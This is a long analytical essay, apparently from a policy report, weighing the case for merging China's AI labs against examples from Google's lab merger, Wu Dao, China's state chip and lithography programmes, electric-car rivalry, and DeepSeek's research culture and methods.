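Google's merger seems to have helped because Brain and DeepMind were duplicating expensive work and neither had enough compute for its plans. Both conditions hold at least as strongly in China, where labs are short of chips and often repeat each other's work. But Moonshot trained its giant Kimi K3 model without a merger, so the chip shortage has not yet kept separate Chinese labs out of large-scale training.

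The other conditions look worse for China. Google already owned both labs, so Pichai could order the merger, choose its leader and pay everyone in the same shares. Even so, there was still friction more than a year later. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have different founders and investors, and Alibaba and ByteDance have large businesses that need the same chips. The state would have to buy these companies out or override them. It would then have to settle disputes like the one between Gemini and Google Cloud, but among firms that have competed for years.

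Google's labs could also build on a single family of in-house chips. They still had to reconcile their code, but that took only months. Reconciling code would be harder for a merged Chinese lab, which would have a mix of Nvidia, Huawei and other chips. Giving each type of chip a different job would help, but the largest training run would then get only part of the pooled compute.

Before 2023, Google had two strong labs under one owner, which is roughly Forethought's suggestion that teams inside a merged project could keep competing. Google gave up this arrangement because it could not sustain two frontier projects. A Chinese project with less compute would have even more trouble supporting rival teams at the frontier. It could still support them in small experiments, if its managers were willing to leave some chips with teams they disagreed with.

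The largest difference is that Google merged two labs in a country that had several others. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60 percent went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, so American AI kept most of the skills that Google lost. If China merged all its leading labs, a researcher who disagreed with the leadership would have no comparable Chinese lab to join. This would make it easier for the merged lab to keep its staff, but an idea its managers rejected might get no serious trial anywhere in the country.

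A merged Chinese lab would still face competition from abroad and could see from American releases what it had missed, but by then it might have lost a lot of time. When Google neglected coding, the United States stayed at the frontier because Anthropic and OpenAI had not. A single Chinese lab that made the same mistake would set back the whole country's frontier effort. FutureSearch estimates that Google had lost six to nine months by June 2026, which is at least as large as the gap that *AI 2027* has China trying to close by merging its labs.

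## Wu Dao and China's state-backed AI institutes

Chinese public bodies have tried something closer to a state merger than Google's merger of two labs it already owned. They have brought AI researchers from separate universities and companies into institutes with a common goal. The most ambitious attempt was Wu Dao, a family of models that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) built in 2020 and 2021. The largest had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time. Two years later BAAI had turned to small models, but people who worked on Wu Dao went on to run Z.ai and Moonshot.

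### Who took part and how they divided the work

China's science ministry and Beijing's city government sponsored the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which opened as a nonprofit in November 2018. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) describes this as a new "big science" approach for a state that had usually only given out research grants. According to *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* (Du, 2021), BAAI's leaders constantly mentioned OpenAI.

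Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, led Wu Dao. His team had more than 100 scientists from Tsinghua, Peking University, Renmin University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and elsewhere, according to Hecate He's *China's GPT-3?* (2021). They worked on four lines of models: Wen Yuan for understanding language, Wen Lan for connecting images with text, Wen Hui for reasoning and writing, and Wen Su for predicting the structure of proteins and other biological molecules.

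Wu Dao was a joint project rather than a merged lab. *FastMoE*, a 2021 paper on the project's training software, lists both Tsinghua and BAAI as employers for five of its six authors. Companies also stayed independent. Baidu's Wang Haifeng sat on BAAI's board while Baidu built its own ERNIE models.

### How much compute Wu Dao used

Ding and Xiao collected what the developers had published about their hardware. For comparison, GPT-3 took 3,650 petaFLOP/s-days of compute to train (a petaFLOP/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day).

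| Wu Dao model | Parameters | Hardware | Compute as a share of GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen Yuan 1.0 | 2.6 billion | 64 Nvidia V100 chips for two weeks | 0.2% |
| Wen Hui 1.0 | 11.3 billion | 64 V100s for two and a half days | 0.04% |
| Wen Lan 1.0 | 1 billion | 128 Nvidia A100s for a week | 2% |
| CogView (draws pictures from text) | 4 billion | 512 V100s, time not given | 9% |
| Wen Lan 2.0 | 5.3 billion | 112 A100s for ten days | 3% |
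| Wen Yuan 2.0 | 11 billion, plus a 198-billion version | Not given | Unknown |

The known figures add up to about 14 percent of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3 alone. They are rough because Ding and Xiao's table and text sometimes disagree, by a factor of seven for one Baidu model. They also exclude the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, for which BAAI published no paper. Du reports that BAAI could use China's supercomputers because some of its core members had worked on them, and that this access helped it launch Wu Dao 2.0 less than three months after the first version.

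Companies' documented training runs that year were larger than BAAI's. The server maker Inspur used 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days to train Yuan 1.0, and Baidu's researchers estimated about 3,634 for ERNIE 3.0 Titan. BAAI had pooled many researchers, but it spread its known compute over several modest models.

### What the 1.75 trillion parameters meant

The record-breaking model used the mixture-of-experts design, in the sparse form that Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google had proposed in 2017. *FastMoE* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) explains how it works. Parts of the model consist of a pool of "experts", each a separate neural network. For every piece of input, a small network called the gate scores all the experts. The model runs only the few with the highest scores, multiplies each one's output by its score, and adds up the results.

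Suppose a model has 100 experts with 10 billion parameters each, and the gate picks two for each word. The model has a trillion parameters but uses only 20 billion of them on each word. Adding another 100 experts would double the parameter count while leaving the computation per word almost unchanged. The extra experts do help, as He and colleagues found when they compared a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary one that needed the same computation. But they help much less than the same number of parameters would in a "dense" model like GPT-3, which uses all of its parameters on every word.

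Parameter counts can be misleading. Alibaba's M6-T, from May 2021, had a trillion parameters, nearly six times as many as GPT-3, but by Ding and Xiao's figures it used less than a fiftieth of the compute. A fairer comparison for the biggest Wu Dao model is Google's Switch Transformer, which was also sparse and had 1.6 trillion parameters.

BAAI's more useful achievement was probably FastMoE, its software for training such models at scale. Google's system depended on Google's own chips, but FastMoE ran on ordinary Nvidia chips with PyTorch, a standard free toolkit, and the team published the code. In *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布*, a report for China's official science newspaper, Hua (2021) called FastMoE the key to breaking a foreign technical bottleneck.

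The published evidence was more modest. He and colleagues tested how FastMoE scaled on only eight chips, and training was 2.5 times as fast on eight chips as on two. Ten months later, *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022), a paper on a competing system, noted that no results from large-scale training with FastMoE were available.

### How well the models performed

Some of the smaller models were good for their time. Wen Hui used a new training method called GLM, in which a model learns by filling in blanks in a text, and it beat several well-known Western models on many language tasks. CogView scored better than OpenAI's DALL-E at drawing pictures from captions, though the team had to translate the captions for the comparison. At the launch of Wu Dao 2.0, BAAI claimed the best results in the world on nine international benchmarks.

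BAAI also said that Wen Yuan 1.0 performed comparably to GPT-3 on 20 Chinese language tasks. The model had 2.6 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, so the result is stronger evidence that training on Chinese helps with Chinese tests than that BAAI had caught up with OpenAI.

Ding and Xiao conclude that Wu Dao 2.0 was overhyped. It was a set of separate models, but news reports described it as a single model that could both write essays and fold proteins. The release also included Alibaba and Tsinghua's M6.

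### Why no lasting series followed

BAAI had focused on building larger models, but size soon became a worse guide to quality. In 2022 DeepMind showed with its Chinchilla model that more training data could matter as much as more parameters, and the race for larger models slowed. BAAI was slow to adapt. In April 2022 it presented BaGuaLu, a 14.5-trillion-parameter model built on a Chinese supercomputer with Tsinghua, Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab, another state-backed institute.

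BAAI also had a plagiarism scandal that month. Readers found more than ten copied sections in its 200-page review of research on large models, which had nearly 100 co-authors. Journalists suspected that senior researchers had passed the writing to graduate students, some of whom had as little as a week to finish a section. Ding and Xiao take this as a sign that BAAI had trouble coordinating so many people. Their point about large collaborations is fair, but a bad literature review doesn't show that the same people trained their models carelessly.

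BAAI released Aquila, an open-source Chinese and English language model, in June 2023, according to The China Project's *This is the state of generative AI in China*. A month later, it released Wu Dao 3.0, a set of compact models that start-ups could run cheaply. In *Wu Dao 3.0*, a commercial guide updated in November 2026, Dilmegani attributes the shift to compact models partly to American chip restrictions and says BAAI still builds such models. By then the restrictions also applied to private labs, so they can't fully explain why companies kept building large models when BAAI did not. The people who had led Wu Dao could also work elsewhere.

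### From Wu Dao to Z.ai and Moonshot

Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* states that Tang and his team created the start-up Zhipu.AI, now Z.ai, to develop uses for Wu Dao and similar tools. In August 2022 Tsinghua, BAAI and Zhipu released GLM-130B, an open model that used the method from Wen Hui. Z.ai's researchers still publish as "Team GLM". One of the team's author lists, cited in *Steel-LLM* (2025), includes Tang, *FastMoE* co-author Zeng Aohan and Du Zhengxiao, the first author of the original GLM paper.

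Moonshot's connection is looser. Its founder and chief executive, Yang Zhilin (Combs, *Who is Zhilin Yang?*, 2026), was also one of *FastMoE*'s six authors. He was then at a company called Recurrent AI, and his e-mail address on the paper began with "kimi", the name Moonshot later gave its models. But BAAI did not train him. He had studied under Tang at Tsinghua until 2015 (InternetUA, *Китайський ШІ-тигр. Хто такий Ян Чжилінь*, 2026) and then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in the United States, where he co-wrote two influential papers on language models and interned at Google Brain and Facebook.

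Moonshot's methods are also hard to attribute to Wu Dao. Mixture-of-experts is older than Wu Dao and common among Chinese labs, so its use in a Moonshot model is weak evidence that Moonshot got it from Wu Dao.

### Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei

Peng Cheng Laboratory opened in Shenzhen in March 2018 with local government backing. In April 2021 it released PanGu-α with Huawei, Peking University and Yang's employer, Recurrent AI. PanGu-α was a dense model, meaning it used all of its roughly 200 billion parameters to process each token, so its parameter count was a more meaningful measure of its size than Wu Dao's. The team trained it on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend chips.

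They stopped training early, after 40 billion tokens of text and 796 petaFLOP/s-days of compute, 22 percent of what GPT-3 used. Ding and Xiao say the model's performance probably suffered from a lack of compute. Private companies were short of compute too. Alibaba had planned to train its PLUG model for 120 days but cut that to 35.

Peng Cheng then tried a looser arrangement that worked better. It lent Huawei chips to Baidu, which combined them with its own Nvidia chips to train ERNIE 3.0 Titan. The model had 260 billion parameters and was the largest dense Chinese model when it came out in December 2021. Baidu got extra compute from the state without handing over its researchers or its plans. Optimists about shared data centres want roughly the same arrangement on a larger scale.

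### A state institute with a different theory

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is skeptical of simply training ever larger models. The city government and two ministries backed its founding in 2020, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Its director, Zhu Song-Chun, is a computer vision expert who returned to China from the University of California, Los Angeles. Zhu's slogan is "small data, big tasks". He thinks an AI needs built-in values that drive it to explore, and a real or simulated world to explore, so that it learns from experience rather than from a fixed set of text.

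*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes the main test of this idea. A sister institute in Wuhan, where Zhu is chief scientist, has built a "social simulator" that models a city with millions of virtual inhabitants. Its developers want to use it to predict the effects of policies and help govern real cities, while the AI learns from what people do. Version 1.0 was running by October 2024, and the developers hoped to extend the project across China.

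The simulator may prove useful to officials, but neither it nor BIGAI's other work had produced a model near the frontier when Hannas and colleagues wrote. They also describe a second state-funded group in the same Wuhan development zone, where the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei were building a more conventional large model called Zidong Taichu. Hannas and colleagues call the two approaches complementary, and the two groups' projects came together at a forum in October 2024. So the state was paying for more than one route to AGI. Zhu was on BAAI's board in 2021 while Tang was pursuing large models there, and both men's approaches could continue because each had its own institute and funding.

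### Failed lab or training ground

In 2026 China's leading models come from companies, and none of these institutes is a serious competitor to them. Wu Dao never really tested the main argument for a merger, though, because BAAI split its chips and researchers among several models, much as Google had done before 2023. Its failure at the frontier is better evidence about bringing researchers together without a single plan than about giving a strong team five times as many chips.

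Another reading is that the state paid for the groundwork that private labs then built on. Z.ai fits this reading well, since it has Wu Dao's leader, several of the project's researchers and one of its methods. But BAAI shouldn't get all the credit, because Tang's Tsinghua group had been building large databases and language tools since 2006, long before BAAI existed. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was already discussing uses for the models with BAAI when Wu Dao 1.0 came out in March 2021, so the company and the state project developed alongside each other. Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China's Surprising AI Leap* (2026) traces Tang and Yang's success to a university lab. Since Tsinghua is a public university, their success is a good argument for state funding of research, but not for pooling.

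DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026) describes talent, investment and policy support still gathering in the capital around Moonshot, Z.ai and others. These firms choose their own research, however. When BAAI was moving to compact models in 2023, Tang and Yang could keep building large ones because they had companies to do it in. If every leading lab had belonged to one state project, they would have had to persuade its managers first. They might have succeeded, and BAAI might have stayed with large models if it had kept more of the people who knew how to build them. But one institution would have made the decision, and BAAI had already misjudged the value of parameter counts.

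## China's state-led effort to make advanced chips

Unlike the academy behind Wu Dao, China's chip industry has to meet a national target. For more than a decade the government has told chip companies what it wants and paid for much of the work. The industry is therefore the closest test of how well the Chinese state can mobilise many organisations to develop a frontier technology.

### How the whole-nation system works

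Chinese officials call the method the "new whole-nation system". The state sets a target, such as building a machine that China can't import, and assigns parts of the work to companies, universities and research institutes. According to Asia Times, Xi Jinping first proposed the system in October 2019, and in September 2022 a Party commission he chairs approved a plan for using it in high technology.

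The original system produced China's first nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and satellites. China was poor at the time, but Party leaders ran the programmes directly, from 1962 through a special commission, and gave large sums to only a few projects (Cheung 2025, *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*). The new version gives business a larger role. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi's 'New National System' Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* summarises the official account, in which firms help to shape the strategy and the state no longer monopolises the direction of research. But Party control has also grown. A central science commission has overseen the system since 2023, and Cheung counts about two dozen "innovation consortia" in which a state-owned company leads universities, institutes and private firms.

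China's chip effort consists mostly of joint projects under one plan. The state appears to have combined rival teams into one company only in lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon.

### The chip funds and the failures

The main source of money is a national investment fund known as the Big Fund. Fortune (2024) lists its three rounds as 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or about $96 billion in total. The first two rounds spread money across the whole industry, and the first backed 23 companies, according to TrendForce. The third focuses on equipment, materials, computing chips and advanced packaging (ways of joining several chips into one unit).

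The industry had some large failures. In 2017 a company called HSMC promised to build a 128-billion-yuan plant for advanced chips in Wuhan, with the backing of a district government. Its founders had no track record in chipmaking, and it closed in 2021 without making a chip. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed group that had borrowed heavily to buy other companies, defaulted on its bonds in 2020 and went into bankruptcy proceedings the next year. In July 2022 the authorities arrested about a dozen officials and executives, including some from Unigroup and the Big Fund. Asia Times reports that they were accused of failing to deliver the expected results.

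These cases are weaker evidence about merging AI labs than they seem. HSMC got its backing from local officials who failed to check whom they were funding, while a merged AI lab would start with teams that have already built good models. Unigroup collapsed, but its memory-chip company, YMTC, survived. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that YMTC had 13 percent of the world market for flash storage in early 2026.

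Beijing expected the state-owned company Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) to deliver a lithography machine by 2022 for making 28-nanometre chips, a generation well behind the leading edge. The machine wasn't ready by then, even though SMEE had a clear target and official support.

### Huawei and SMIC's AI chips

The most important gain for AI is the Ascend series, which Huawei designs and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures. SMIC can make chips of the generation labelled "7-nanometre", which Taiwan's TSMC has since moved well beyond. It does this without the most advanced lithography machines, and many of its chips are defective as a result. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, below 50 percent, compared with 90 percent at TSMC.

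Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and aimed for 400,000 of the 910 series in 2025. By one estimate that Blablová and Rahman cite, Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million of the chips' main components from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

Goujon and colleagues project that output will rise quickly. Even with very poor yields and only a quarter of China's 7-nanometre capacity, they expect China to make enough processors for about 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027. With a 50 percent yield and half the capacity, it could make enough for more than six million. Nvidia shipped six million of its Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025, so China's best case for 2027 is roughly Nvidia's output two years earlier. Blackwell chips are also much more powerful, with the B200 doing three times as many calculations per second as Huawei's Ascend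 910C, according to Blablová and Rahman.

A shortage of memory may keep output well below these figures. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and South Korean and American companies control nearly all of the supply. US rules ban its sale to China. China's ChangXin Memory was aiming to mass-produce a version in 2026, but Goujon and colleagues say its ability to do so is unproven.

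Chinese companies have done better with other chipmaking equipment. The five largest Chinese suppliers have recently grown by 36 percent a year, while the five largest foreign suppliers' sales in China fell slightly. Naura, one of the Chinese five, makes nearly every kind of tool except lithography machines and now sells more in China than Tokyo Electron or America's KLA does. Foreign suppliers still have about three-quarters of the market.

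It is hard to say how much of this success is due to the whole-nation system. The equipment makers had subsidies, but they also had several domestic rivals and a sudden influx of customers who feared losing access to foreign tools. Lithography has had the most central coordination and is still the furthest behind, but it is also the hardest part, so a simple comparison would make coordination look less effective than it is.

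### The lithography effort

The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. They produce it by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, then focus it with mirrors that take months to make. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips.

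The state runs the project, and Huawei coordinates a network of companies and institutes with thousands of engineers. The Shenzhen team depended on former ASML employees, some of whom worked under false names, and on parts salvaged from older ASML machines. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while a camera films each desk. Those who reassemble a component successfully get a bonus.

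The outlook was not much clearer by October 2026. A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed its own EUV light source with an output of 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that this is far below commercial requirements and that experts doubt China will have a viable machine within a decade. That forecast is gloomier than the one Reuters reported, but the two partly concern different milestones, since a prototype can print a few working chips years before anyone could run a factory with it.

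China is further along with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the previous generation, which can also make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, July 2026) reported that a state-owned company called Aishengna had begun making them and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML's figure is 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

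Aishengna is the closest thing in the chip industry to a state merger of rival labs. It has taken in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. The result lends some support to the case for merging the AI labs, since SMEE had missed its deadline working alone. But Yuliangsheng had a prototype in testing in 2025, and nobody has said publicly when its team joined. The merger may have helped China manufacture a machine that one of the teams had already worked out how to build on its own.

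The machines also depend on foreign parts. The Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng's machine uses lenses from Germany's Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*).

### Why coordination suits lithography

Coordination helps toolmakers and chip factories take a step that neither has much reason to take first. A toolmaker can't make its machine reliable until a factory has run thousands of silicon wafers through it, but the factory loses money on every wafer that an unreliable machine spoils. Huawei can get both sides to act because it invests in the toolmakers and helps get their machines into factories, including SMIC's. Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan told the Financial Times that the work needs thousands of suppliers and customers moving together, and "a central orchestrating power" to organise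 them. Global Times (2022) quotes a Chinese analyst, Fu Liang, making a similar argument that small firms have neither the capital nor the research ability to develop lithography machines by themselves.

The project's managers also know what they are trying to build. Former ASML engineer Jeff Koch told Reuters that China isn't "starting from zero", because commercial EUV machines exist. In 2022, the Chinese news site Yicai called the whole-nation system feasible because the technologies China wanted already had "clear references". Managers can measure a light source's power in watts and a factory's progress by its yield. A graduate can earn a bonus for reassembling a component because people already know what it should look like when finished.

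Secrecy also does less harm when the design is already known. Reuters reports that Huawei keeps its chip teams isolated from one another. That is tolerable when each team works to a specification that somebody else has written. Isolation would probably do much more harm in AI research, where one group's discovery may solve another's problem.

In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China argues that advanced chipmaking is an engineering problem and that the state can do little more to speed it up. She thinks the state can help more by making better use of existing computing power, for example by sending work to half-empty data centres. Her argument supports sharing data centres, but not merging labs.

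Pressure from the state can also lead people to exaggerate their progress. *Beijing Calls for "Extraordinary Measures" to Boost Tech Self-Sufficiency* (Goodrich, 2025) compares the latest chip push with Xi's campaign against poverty, in which officials allegedly falsified statistics to meet their targets. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist, told Jo that China had announced an earlier lithography machine to great excitement a few years ago, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. A merged AI lab would also be tempted to exaggerate, and AI benchmarks are easier to game than a chip factory's yield.

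### How far frontier AI resembles chipmaking

Reproducing a capability that another lab has already shown is a lot like copying a lithography machine. The team knows the goal is reachable, can test its model against the original, and can learn from published papers or the other model's outputs. China's separate labs already do this well, which is why they trail by months rather than decades. A merged lab might do it well too. Lithography needed a coordinator partly because SMEE had failed without one, but an AI lab with enough chips can train a model without first persuading thousands of suppliers to cooperate.

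By contrast, nobody can write a specification for the next AI method or say in advance which team will find it, and a manager may not recognise a promising result when it appears. The Beijing academy misjudged what was promising when it put its faith in parameter counts, and so did Google when it neglected coding. Chinese planners seem aware of the problem. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University, writing in the same DigiChina forum, notes that the new Five-Year Plan promises leading companies more freedom to choose their technical routes in state-funded projects. Cheung likewise describes Beijing as building a system for original research, separate from its older one for absorbing foreign technology.

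The best reply from supporters of a merger is that much of frontier AI is now engineering. Developers know that a larger training run with more data usually produces a better model, and they can predict from small runs roughly how much better. The hard part is getting tens of thousands of chips to work together without constant failures. That task has known methods and measurable milestones, and it benefits from concentrating resources. Blablová and Rahman argued in 2025 that domestic chips couldn't support frontier training partly because they were divided among dozens of developers. A merged lab could pool them. It could also leave risky exploration to American labs and copy whatever worked, which would be enough if China only wanted to stay close behind.

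How well this approach works depends on how fast the methods change. The lithography team is trying to build a type of machine that has made commercial chips since 2019 and is still worth building seven years later. An AI method can be out of date within a year, so a merged lab that spent its first year combining staff and software might become very good at using outdated methods.

Reuters' sources compare the lithography effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb and so shows that central command can also produce something new. However, physicists already had strong reasons to believe that a bomb would work, and the project paid for several ways of producing its fuel at once because nobody knew which would succeed. A merged AI lab that was short of chips could try several approaches at once only in small experiments.

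### Rivalry in electric cars

In electric cars, China has succeeded through rivalry instead. The central government subsidised the industry but let many companies compete. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* explains that provinces join such races because local officials win promotion through visible successes in the sectors Beijing favours. Hundreds of companies registered to make electric cars in the 2010s. One of the survivors, BYD, sold more battery-powered cars than Tesla in 2025.

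Competition between companies helped when the state favoured the wrong battery technology. For several years the subsidy rules favoured nickel-based batteries, which store more energy for their weight. Some Chinese companies kept improving cheaper iron-based batteries, and by 2021 these were the more common type in the country's new electric cars. Under a single national carmaker, the engineers who preferred iron would have needed permission to continue.

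The waste was enormous. Some companies claimed subsidies for vehicles they had never built. Most of the entrants failed, leaving idle factories and owners who couldn't get their vehicles repaired, and the survivors fought such a damaging price war that Beijing began campaigning against excessive competition. The solar industry also has too much capacity. According to Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University in the DigiChina forum, Chinese factories can make about 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year. That is more than three times what China installed in 2025.

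China could let carmakers fail because they did not use up anything their rivals couldn't replace. In AI, every failed training run takes scarce compute that another lab could have used. The car industry's history is therefore a much better argument for keeping five or six strong AI labs than for keeping every company that wants to train a model.

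## DeepSeek: a small independent lab with its own chips

Opponents of a merger cite DeepSeek more often than any other Chinese lab. No ministry set its goals, yet in January 2025 it released a reasoning model that roughly matched one OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, gives much of the credit to its researchers' freedom, but the lab also had far more chips than most start-ups.

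### The hedge fund behind the lab

Liang made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer model. According to a Financial Times account relayed by Fortune (2025), he began buying thousands of Nvidia processors as a side project in 2021. The United States had not yet restricted their sale to China. One business partner recalled that nobody took Liang seriously when he talked about a cluster of 10,000 chips, because they thought only giants like ByteDance and Alibaba could build one. High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would "explore the essence of AGI", and DeepSeek started a month later with the fund's backing.

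By 2024 Liang had 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. According to Chinese journalists who interviewed him that July, no other Chinese company outside big tech had a comparable reserve. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which includes a translation of the interview, also reports a much higher guess by the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips. With either number of chips, Liang could start training large models without asking a cloud company or a ministry for compute.

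### How researchers get time and chips

In the 2024 interview Liang called DeepSeek "entirely bottom-up". It had no separate departments and generally did not define people's roles in advance. Anyone with an idea could use the training cluster without approval and recruit interested colleagues. When an idea showed promise, management assigned people and chips to it. Most of the staff were recent graduates or students finishing doctorates, and Liang said he hired for passion and curiosity.

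Liang gave a similar account to investors in May 2026, if the leaked records are accurate. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, DeepSeek tries to keep assigned work to half of each person's time. Researchers spend the other half on whatever interests them, as long as compute is available. His 2024 account did not include that condition, so chips may have become scarcer inside the lab. He also spends much of his effort refusing projects unrelated to making models more intelligent.

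Both accounts come from the founder, Liang, who was trying to attract recruits in 2024 and investors in 2026. Together they describe a company where staff can start projects freely, but Liang decides which ones grow and has kept the company to a single goal.

He also told the investors that open-ended research uses few chips, according to a translation of the leaked transcript by the consultancy Momentum Works. He compared it to a lucky dip that anyone can reach into. If he is right, a merger would add little to open-ended research, because researchers doing it need time and permission.

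### Multi-head latent attention

The best-known result of this system is multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in May 2024. MLA reduces the memory a model needs while generating text.

A language model writes one token at a time. For each new token it computes a query, which works like a search request. It compares the query with a key for every earlier token, and uses the results to set how much of each token's value, the information it carries, to mix in. Parts of the model called heads do this in parallel. The chip stores the keys and values so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at each step. For a long text, the stored keys and values can take up more memory than the chip has.

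MLA stores a short summary instead:

1. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, h. It multiplies h by a matrix D to get a much shorter list, c = Dh, called the latent. It learns D during training, and so learns what is worth keeping.
2. The chip stores c and does not store the keys and values.
3. A second matrix, U, would turn the latent back into a key, Uc. The model needs that key only to multiply it by the query q, and q · (Uc) equals (Uᵀq) · c. It can therefore adjust the query once and compare it directly with the stored latents. A similar shortcut works for the values.
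4. Models usually mark a token's position by rotating its key, which would break the shortcut. DeepSeek therefore stores a small extra key that carries only the position.

V2 represents each token with 5,120 numbers in each of its 60 layers. Ordinary attention at that width would store 5,120 numbers each for the keys and the values. V2 stores 512 for the latent and 64 for the position, about 6 percent as many. For a text of 128,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, V2 needs about 9 gigabytes instead of 157. An A100 has at most 80 gigabytes, so ordinary attention would need two chips for this storage alone. In DeepSeek's own tests, models with MLA performed at least as well as models with ordinary attention.

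Liang said in 2024 that the idea came from a young researcher who had reviewed the main trends in attention and decided to design an alternative. DeepSeek formed a team around it and spent months getting it to work. An AI researcher told the interviewers at the time that most companies would have rejected such an idea at the decision stage, because people lacked the confidence to change a part of the model that had hardly changed in years. In a merged lab, the young researcher would have needed a manager willing to give him a team.

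Liang estimated in 2024 that the best Chinese labs needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same results because of weaker model designs and training, and twice as much again because their models learned less from the same data. Closing that fourfold gap with better methods would have raised China's effective compute as much as giving every lab four times as many chips.

### Group relative policy optimisation

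The second advance, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), made it cheaper to train models to reason. In reinforcement learning, a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. It is hard to judge how good an answer is, because a correct answer to a very hard problem should be reinforced more strongly than a correct answer to an easy one, which teaches the model little.

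The usual method handles this with a second neural network, called a value model, which predicts how well the first model will do. Training then rewards answers that beat the prediction. The value model is often about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. It also has to score unfinished solutions, which is hard when one wrong step near the end can spoil the solution.

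GRPO replaces the prediction with a comparison between several answers to the same problem:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem.
2. A program or another model scores each answer. In mathematics a program can simply check the final result.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. The result is called the advantage.
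4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. It limits the size of each change so that the model does not drift too far at once.

If the model writes four answers and only one is right, that one scores 1 and the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

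GRPO first appeared in February 2024 in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues), a paper about a small mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's three core contributors were interns from Tsinghua and Peking universities. DeepSeek has said less about how it arrived at GRPO than about the origin of MLA, but the paper fits Liang's description of young people trying things at small scale. The gain was modest at first, with GRPO training raising the model's score on a standard set of competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 percent.

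Eleven months later DeepSeek applied the method to V3, a model nearly a hundred times larger. It gave the model only problems and automatic checks, with no human-written examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6 to 71 percent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The tests differ and R1-Zero trained for longer, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that a cheap idea from interns became important only when DeepSeek had a large model to use it on.

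### What V3 cost and how R1 compared

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, from December 2024, is the source of the widely repeated claim that DeepSeek trained a frontier model for under $6 million. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The report prices each chip-hour at $2:

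| Stage of training | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from 14.8 trillion tokens of text and code | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

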